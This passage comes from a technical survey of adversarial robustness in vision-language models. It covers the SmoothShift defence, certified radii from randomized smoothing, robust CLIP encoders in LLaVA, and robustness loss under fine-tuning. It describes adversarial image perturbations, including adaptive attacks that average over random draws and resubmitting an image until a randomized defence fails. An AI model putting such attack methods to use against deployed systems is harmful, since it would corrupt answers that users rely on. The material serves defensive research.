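*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) tested a random defence for LVLMs against both kinds of attacker. The defence picks one way of smoothing the image and one small shift, rotation or change of scale. It then passes the single altered image to the model, so it needs no vote and no gate.

Moving the image matters because an image encoder cuts it into patches. Chen and colleagues shifted attacked images sideways, so that pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the other. A shift of three pixels restored LLaVA's correct answer to a question, but a shift of 14 pixels did not. LLaVA's patches are 14 pixels wide, so the longer shift moves each piece of the perturbation into the next patch without changing its position within the patch. In tests on Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, shifts of exactly one or two patch widths also gave much less protection than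 other shifts. This is good evidence that moving an image protects it mainly by breaking the perturbation's alignment with the patches.

The next table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's results when the attacker ignores the defence and has a budget of 4/255. Caption scores are CIDEr on COCO, and TextVQA scores are the percentage of correct answers to questions about text in pictures. Frequency compression discards fine detail, and AOM moves the image's embedding towards the average embedding of noisy copies.

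| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.13 | 14.95 | 48.61 | 10.92 |
| DBD | 114.86 | 19.36 | 47.06 | 11.64 |
| CSR | 112.33 | 71.27 | 46.86 | 24.18 |
| Frequency compression | 115.35 | 91.84 | 35.69 | 28.96 |
| AOM | 111.98 | 88.42 | 46.89 | 34.14 |
| SmoothShift | 114.25 | 101.94 | 45.78 | 42.42 |

SmoothShift recovers most of the lost performance but slightly lowers performance on clean images. Most of the benefit comes from movement. On attacked images, the caption score was 93.95 with movement alone and 65.30 with smoothing alone.

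DBD hardly helps, although it scored above 90% on attacked images with CLIP. The comparison may be unfair to DBD, because it selects views by the entropy of their class probabilities, and a captioning model has no fixed list of classes. CSR's caption score was lower under the weaker attack, with a budget of 2/255 (63.96), than at 4/255, and the same happened on the other three datasets. Its gate is probably the cause, since weaker attacks may change the embedding too little for the gate to detect but enough to spoil the answer.

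All these results assume the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Chen and colleagues also ran two tests with attackers who knew about SmoothShift. In the first, they computed a perturbation for one shift and tested it with that shift and with others. It generally did more damage when the shifts matched, so keeping secret which shift is drawn helps.

In the second test, on TextVQA, the attacker averaged over fresh random draws and used gradients through almost all of the defence. Accuracy fell, and generally fell further with more draws, but it stayed above that of undefended LLaVA at both 2/255 and 4/255. SmoothShift therefore seems to give some protection, but less than the table suggests.

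That result has two limits. The attack averaged over at most 20 draws, and the downward trend suggests that averaging over more might make it stronger. The test also gave each image one fixed draw for all five rounds of the attack. In a system that makes a new draw every time, an attacker could keep submitting the same image until a draw failed to stop the attack.

### When noisy copies give a proof

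For one kind of random alteration, there is a guarantee that no attack can break. In randomized smoothing, the software adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading class wins with a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other class has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then no perturbation shorter than

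$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. $R$ is the certified radius, $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length means the square root of the summed squared changes.

The formula is closely related to the one Ford and colleagues gave for a linear model. If $p_B = 1 - p_A$, it reduces to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is exactly the distance to a linear model's boundary. The proof shows that no classifier that gives the leading class a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies has a smoothed answer that is easier to change than a linear classifier's. The guarantee therefore holds for any network, regardless of the shape of its boundary or what the attacker knows.

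Take $\sigma = 0.25$ for pixel values from 0 to 1, and suppose that the model recognises the golden retriever in 99% of noisy copies and gives all the others the same wrong label. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.326, the radius is

$$R = 0.125 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 0.58$$

An attacker limited to this length could change about 1,375 of the 150,528 values by 4/255 each, or all of them by only 0.38/255 each. As with the linear classifier, withstanding a change of 4/255 to every value would take so much noise that hardly any of the picture would remain.

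The number of copies also limits the radius, because the software has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. If all $n$ copies get the same answer, the software can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. With 64 copies, the number R-TPT uses, this bound is 0.898 and the radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ is 0.32. With 1,000 copies, the radius is 0.62. A proof therefore needs many more copies than a typical vote. It also depends on the shape of Gaussian noise, so it doesn't apply to a vote over crops and flips.

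Measured protection can far exceed proven protection. Malik and colleagues found that uniform noise of up to 48/255 restored much of CLIP's accuracy under an attack at 4/255. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, about 0.11, would certify a radius of 0.25 at 99% agreement, or about 0.17/255 per value. A certificate is only a lower limit on what a model withstands, so attacks beyond that radius may also fail, but the only evidence for this comes from the attacks researchers have tried.

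The theorem applies to CLIP once the user has fixed the list of class prompts. Adding "Labrador" to the list could take votes from "golden retriever" and shrink the radius, so each new list needs a new certificate. The software can store the embeddings of the noisy copies and compare them with the new prompts instead of encoding the images again. This doesn't work for an LVLM, which must answer each new question once for every noisy copy. Free text also needs a rule for when differently worded answers count as the same, so certification is more practical for multiple-choice questions than for captions.

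## Whether robustness carries over to other tasks

Few people use an image encoder only for the task on which its developer made it robust. They may use it to classify new kinds of images, connect it to a language model that answers questions, or train it further for work such as locating objects. Premise 4 is that robustness carries over in these cases. Weaknesses can carry over too. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes attackers who download a public encoder and compute perturbations that fool the models built on it, even after fine-tuning.

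Some robustness should carry over, because the limit that Schlarmann and colleagues proved for similarities with text has a counterpart for other tasks. Suppose that the encoder $f$ stays fixed, that no attack within the budget moves an image's embedding by more than $D$, and that the new task uses a linear score with weights $w$. Then

$$\left|\,w \cdot f(x+\delta) - w \cdot f(x)\,\right| \le \|w\|\, D$$

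whatever the task is. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a related theoretical result, a close link between low loss in adversarial contrastive training and robustness on later supervised tasks.

The limit is less useful for tasks that depend on fine distinctions. Suppose the embeddings of a dog and a bus are 20 apart, while those of signs reading PARK and BARK are 2 apart. A linear score that goes from −1 at one embedding to +1 at the other needs a weight vector of length 0.1 for the dog and bus, but of length 1 for the signs. An attack that moves an embedding by 5 can change the score for the dog and bus by at most 0.5, which isn't enough to change the answer, but it can change the score for the signs by up to 5, which is enough.

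### New datasets for the same task

Adversarially fine-tuned classifiers keep much of their robustness on new datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder, trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, was almost as robust on 13 other datasets as on ImageNet. TeCoA, which trains on class labels, lost more than a quarter of its robust accuracy on those datasets.

How much robustness carries over depends on the training images and their labels. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same type of encoder, ViT-L/14, on COCO instead of ImageNet. COCO's photographs have captions and labels for 80 object categories. On 11 other datasets, FARE averaged 58.3% accuracy on clean images and 21.6% under attack at 4/255, while TeCoA averaged 40.4% and 16.5%.

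TeCoA was worse at recognising car models when trained on COCO instead of ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 20.3% compared with 37.9%. COCO has a single category for cars, so training on its labels doesn't penalise an encoder for confusing one car model with another. FARE uses no labels, and its accuracy was almost the same after training on either dataset (63.8% with ImageNet and 61.9% with COCO).

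Wang and colleagues propose a method called DAFT (dual adversarial fine-tuning), which adds captions to FARE's loss:

$$L_{\text{DAFT}} = \max\left(0,\; s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{own}} + 0.2\right) + 0.5\,\left\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $s_{\text{own}}$ is the cosine similarity between the attacked image and its own caption, and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is its highest similarity to any other caption in the batch. If $s_{\text{own}}$ is 0.20 and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.25, the first term is 0.25. The term reaches zero once the correct caption leads by 0.2. DAFT averaged 57.4% on clean images and 23.0% on images attacked at 4/255. Its robustness was slightly higher than FARE's, and its clean accuracy was lower by a slightly smaller amount.

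### The same encoder in a new task

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested robust encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model is Vicuna-7B. They fine-tuned FARE again at 4/255 on images of 336 by 336 pixels, the size LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder takes. The table gives results for 500 images per dataset. COCO is scored with CIDEr, and the other datasets by the percentage of correct answers. OK-VQA's questions require outside knowledge, and TextVQA's are about text in the picture.

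| Test set | CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | CLIP, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 121.30 | 108.69 | 12.86 | 67.22 |
| VQAv2 | 75.46 | 67.10 | 28.40 | 40.94 |
| OK-VQA | 56.32 | 52.40 | 11.72 | 30.36 |
| TextVQA | 42.86 | 31.00 | 6.20 | 15.52 |

FARE improved robustness on all four test sets, although it was trained without captions, questions or a language model. Replacing CLIP with FARE lowered the score on clean images by 7% on OK-VQA, 10% on COCO, 11% on VQAv2 and 28% on TextVQA. The attack then reduced FARE's clean score by between 38% (COCO) and 50% (TextVQA).

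The attack in this table is fairly weak. It runs for 100 steps at half precision and uses a single reference caption or answer. A stronger version uses several references and attacks the surviving images again at higher precision. At a budget of 8/255, it lowered FARE's COCO score to 17.91, compared with 48.55 under the weaker attack. Schlarmann and colleagues used a similar strong attack at 4/255, and their own FARE encoder scored 40.9. The score of 67.22 can be fairly compared with CLIP's under the same attack, but it overstates how well LLaVA would withstand a stronger one.

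FARE also made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object was present. The F1 score fell from 86.4 with CLIP to 77.1 with FARE, close to the drop that Schlarmann and colleagues had measured.

Wang and colleagues claim that label-based methods such as TeCoA fail to generalise to question answering. They put their COCO-trained encoders into LLaVA without retraining it, then tested it on 1,000 images from each of two caption datasets and four question datasets. The table gives average CIDEr scores for captions and average percentage accuracy for questions.

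| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 55.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 12.6 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 16.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 66.1 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 42.5 | 25.9 | 16.1 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 18.8 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 20.6 | 47.5 | 30.1 | 16.6 |

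These results don't support the strong form of the claim. At 2/255, TeCoA raised accuracy on questions from 2.5% to 26.1%, about nine-tenths of what FARE achieved, and at 8/255 it scored slightly higher than FARE. TeCoA's disadvantages are its large loss of clean accuracy and its weaker protection for captions.

TeCoA's lead at 8/255 comes from one dataset, VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. Without VizWiz, FARE leads 14.6% to 13.7%. The VizWiz results are also odd on clean images, where TeCoA raised accuracy from 38.8% to 42.5%. Some VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photograph, so a model that recognises less may score higher by declining to answer.

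Wang and colleagues also report that replacing DAFT's captions with class labels lowered average accuracy on questions at 2/255 from 30.1% to 25.9%, which they present as evidence for captions. However, all three averages in the class-label row are identical to PMG-AFT's, so the row may repeat PMG-AFT's results. When Waseda and colleagues added ImageNet labels to FARE, robust accuracy on other classification datasets rose slightly. TeCoA's weak results are therefore more likely due to COCO's coarse labels than to labels in general. With ImageNet training, Schlarmann and colleagues found that TeCoA and FARE protected LLaVA's answers about equally well.

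Robustness to computed perturbations doesn't necessarily help with images that are misleading in other ways. Jia and colleagues tested 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, on photographs with misleading text, on ImageNet-A, and on generated pictures of animals. The generated pictures came from prompts that a genetic algorithm had chosen to cause errors, such as a request for green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. The tasks were classification, question answering and segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to an object).

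The adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of these tests. In classification, they scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with the wrong names attached. The loss on ImageNet-A agrees with the large drop that Wang, Xie and colleagues measured for FARE. Google's SigLIP2 did best overall.

The results for segmentation and question answering are less certain. For segmentation, Jia and colleagues attached the CLIPSeg decoder, which was designed for ordinary CLIP and may suit the fine-tuned encoders less well. For ImageNet-A and the generated pictures, software produced the reference outlines and GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers. Any errors in these outlines, questions or answers would affect the scores.

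### Robustness after further fine-tuning

Further training can change the weights that made a model robust. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) studied this for corruptions, before large vision-language models became common. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two trained on ImageNet with augmentation, one using ANT's learned noise and the other using DeepAugment and AugMix together. They also included Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size.

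In the first experiment, they froze each network and trained only the added parts that detect objects in COCO photographs or segment scenes from the ADE20K dataset. They then applied ImageNet-C's 15 types of corruption to the test images and calculated the share of performance lost:

$$1 - \frac{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} P_c}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $P_c$ is the score under corruption $c$. The table gives this loss in per cent for two of the four families of corruption.

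| Network | Detection, noise | Detection, weather | Segmentation, noise | Segmentation, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 17.6 | 49.0 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 21.9 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 16.4 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 19.1 |
| Swin-T | 18.0 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 14.3 |

When the network stayed frozen, both its robustness and the limits of that robustness carried over to the new tasks. ANT, which trains on noise, greatly reduced the loss from noise in both tasks but barely affected the loss from weather. The broader combination of DeepAugment and AugMix reduced both losses.

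In the second experiment, Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network. The augmented ResNets still lost less than the ordinary one in detection and segmentation, but Swin-T lost the least. The benefit disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust. Testing frozen networks on CIFAR-10 as well would show whether fine-tuning erased the robustness or whether the robustness never carried over to such small images.

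Yamada and Otani argue that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from a network's architecture. Swin-T is imperfect evidence for this. Standard training for Swin models includes Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment, so some of its advantage may come from augmentation.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured robustness repeatedly during fine-tuning, across 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods. Adversarial robustness first rose with accuracy, then peaked and declined as training continued. The early rise is expected, because a model has to learn a task before it can do it under attack. The later decline suggests that long fine-tuning erases robustness. Methods that adjusted layers in the middle of the network, such as the attention layers, balanced accuracy and robustness better than updating every weight or only the last layer.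 Robustness to natural distribution shift, by contrast, stayed close to accuracy.

A developer who fine-tunes for a new task would benefit from measuring robustness during training and keeping the best version, instead of training until clean accuracy stops rising.

### Augmentation when training robots

A developer can also add augmentation during the further training, though Yamada and Otani warn that naive augmentation can reduce performance on the new task. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, found a much more severe case of this in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are vision-language models with an added component that outputs a robot's movements.

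The experiments used two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, in simulated tabletop tasks. Both had learned from demonstrations, and the researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. One part of the system, the actor, chooses the movements, and another part, the critic, estimates the remaining reward. The robot always acted on clean images, and the researchers altered only the copies used to update the model.

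The main alteration, called overlay, blends the camera image with an unrelated photograph in equal parts, much as mixup blends two training images. The table gives success rates in per cent on the training tasks and on 1,662 tasks with changed textures, lighting, layouts, camera positions or sensor noise. The researchers stopped some failed runs early.

| Images altered for | π0.5, training tasks | π0.5, changed tasks | GR00T, training tasks | GR00T, changed tasks |
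|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.2 | 73.9 | 95.4 | 66.0 |
| Actor and critic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Actor only | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Critic only | 98.0 | 81.7 | 97.4 | 66.0 |

Altering the actor's images ruined both models. Altering only the critic's improved π0.5 by 7.8 points on the changed tasks but didn't help GR00T on average. Shifting the critic's images by up to 10 pixels did help GR00T, raising its score from 66.0% to 76.0%. Earlier work on small convolutional networks recommended augmenting images for both the actor and the critic, but that advice doesn't carry over to these models.

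The training method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), is a better explanation for the collapse than a violation of premise 1. Premise 1 is probably not the problem, because overlay leaves the objects where they were and so doesn't change the right movement. PPO compares an action's current probability with its probability when the robot took it, and restricts updates when the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The robot chose the action from a clean image, so if the overlay lowers that action's probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio is 0.4 before the actor has learned anything. Grooten and Vanschoren also attribute the collapse to the large share of updates that PPO restricted.

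The critic influences the actor through its estimates. If $V(s)$ is the expected future reward in situation $s$ and $r$ is the reward just received, an action's immediate contribution is

$$r + 0.99\,V(s_{\text{next}}) - V(s)$$

Suppose an action brings no reward yet but raises the critic's estimate of future reward from 0.50 to 0.60. Multiplying the new estimate by a discount factor of 0.99 and subtracting the old one gives 0.094. Because this result is positive, training makes the action more likely. Grooten and Vanschoren argue that a critic trained on altered images gives more reliable estimates, which then improve the actor.

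This could explain a general improvement, but the rise in success under sensor noise from 40.7% to 67.8% on π0.5 is harder to explain, because the actor never saw an altered image during this training and the vision-language part stayed frozen. The pattern does resemble premise 2. Overlay gave its largest gains on sensor noise in both models, while shifting helped most with changed camera positions. Combining the two worked less well than using the better one alone.

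The size of the gains is uncertain because the researchers trained each version only once. They evaluated one fixed version of each model twice, and the scores differed by 0.06 and 1.77 points, but this doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Overlay at five strengths, with the photograph making up between 10% and 90% of the blend, beat the unaugmented π0.5 by 2.7 to 7.8 points. Overlay's gain is therefore less likely to be luck, but all five comparisons rely on the same unaugmented run. The collapse is much better supported, since it occurred in both models and was almost total.

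### Why robustness or accuracy is lost

An encoder's robustness may fail to carry over to a new task for at least four reasons. The encoder may have lost details that the task needs, or the attack may target a loss that the robust training didn't use. Further fine-tuning may have overwritten the robustness, or the language model may have a weakness of its own. Malik and colleagues ran several experiments on LLaVA that help separate these explanations.

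The clearest evidence concerns lost detail. Malik and colleagues compared AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H, two large encoders trained on attacked image-text pairs from the web. Only AdvXL-H was also adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table compares both encoders with CLIP and FARE under the stronger attack.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | TextVQA, clean | COCO, 8/255 | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
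| CLIP | 121.30 | 42.86 | 1.63 | 0.00 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 31.00 | 17.91 | 5.66 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.33 | 20.96 | 43.90 | 8.12 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.66 | 42.26 | 57.23 | 17.76 |

With the encoder that had extra ImageNet training, LLaVA answered only half as many TextVQA questions correctly on clean images. ImageNet's labels seldom depend on text in a photograph, so fine-tuning on them can remove an encoder's ability to read it. The drop can't be due to an attack on a different loss, because these images weren't attacked, or to LLaVA's training overwriting what the encoder had learned, because that training leaves the encoder frozen. AdvXLCLIP-H read text almost as well as CLIP and was far more robust, so an encoder can be robust without losing the ability to read.

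Malik and colleagues also propose a way to check an encoder before connecting it to a language model. They train a matrix $W$ to convert the robust encoder's output $f_r(x)$ into CLIP's embedding $f_0(x)$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(1 - \cos\left(f_0(x_i),\, W f_r(x_i)\right)\right)$$

over batches of $B$ images. They then use the converted embeddings for zero-shot classification under attack. Encoders with adversarial image-text pretraining did well, while those trained only on ImageNet did much worse. The results in LLaVA followed the same pattern. A ViT-B/16 trained adversarially on ImageNet alone gave a clean TextVQA accuracy of just 9.80%, although its smaller size may account for some of that.

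Another experiment gives direct evidence that further training, even on attacked images, can overwrite an encoder's existing robustness. Malik and colleagues took LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L, a smaller version of the same encoder, and trained it on images attacked through the language model's own loss. The average caption score under the strong attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5 when they left the encoder frozen, but fell to 35.1 when they updated the encoder as well.

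The same experiment makes it less likely that the main problem is a mismatch between losses. If the encoder had been weak because its earlier training used a different loss, updating it on the attacker's loss should have helped. But the damage from overwriting may have hidden a benefit, so the result doesn't rule this explanation out.

Training only the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder raised accuracy on questions under the strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. At least some of the weakness therefore lies outside the encoder, or the language model can learn to compensate for the encoder's errors. But the language model can't compensate for an encoder as fragile as ordinary CLIP. With that encoder, the same training lowered the average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left scores on both tasks at or near zero under the strong attack.

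The choice of encoder mattered more than this extra training. The average caption score under the strong attack was 13.0 with FARE and 41.6 with AdvXLCLIP-L, and accuracy on questions was 14.2% with FARE and 25.9% with AdvXLCLIP-L. Part of the difference may come from how LLaVA was adapted to each encoder. The paper calls FARE a "plug-and-play" baseline, which suggests it was swapped in without retraining the language model, but it also lists FARE's results under standard LLaVA training. If only AdvXLCLIP-L had a language model trained to work with it, the comparison is biased in its favour.

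Measurements of the visual features suggest that the language model may magnify small errors. In the adversarially trained LLaVA, the features of clean and attacked images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 for ordinary CLIP. Yet a strong attack reduced the model's average caption score from 92.1 to 43.5. However, the two measurements may have used attacks of different strength, and a high average similarity can hide a change in one important detail.

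A direct test would keep the encoder and language model fixed and compare two attacks with the same budget. The first would move the encoder's output as far as possible, and the second would maximise the language model's loss. If the second attack did more damage while moving the encoder's output less, the language model's sensitivity to particular changes would explain the difference.
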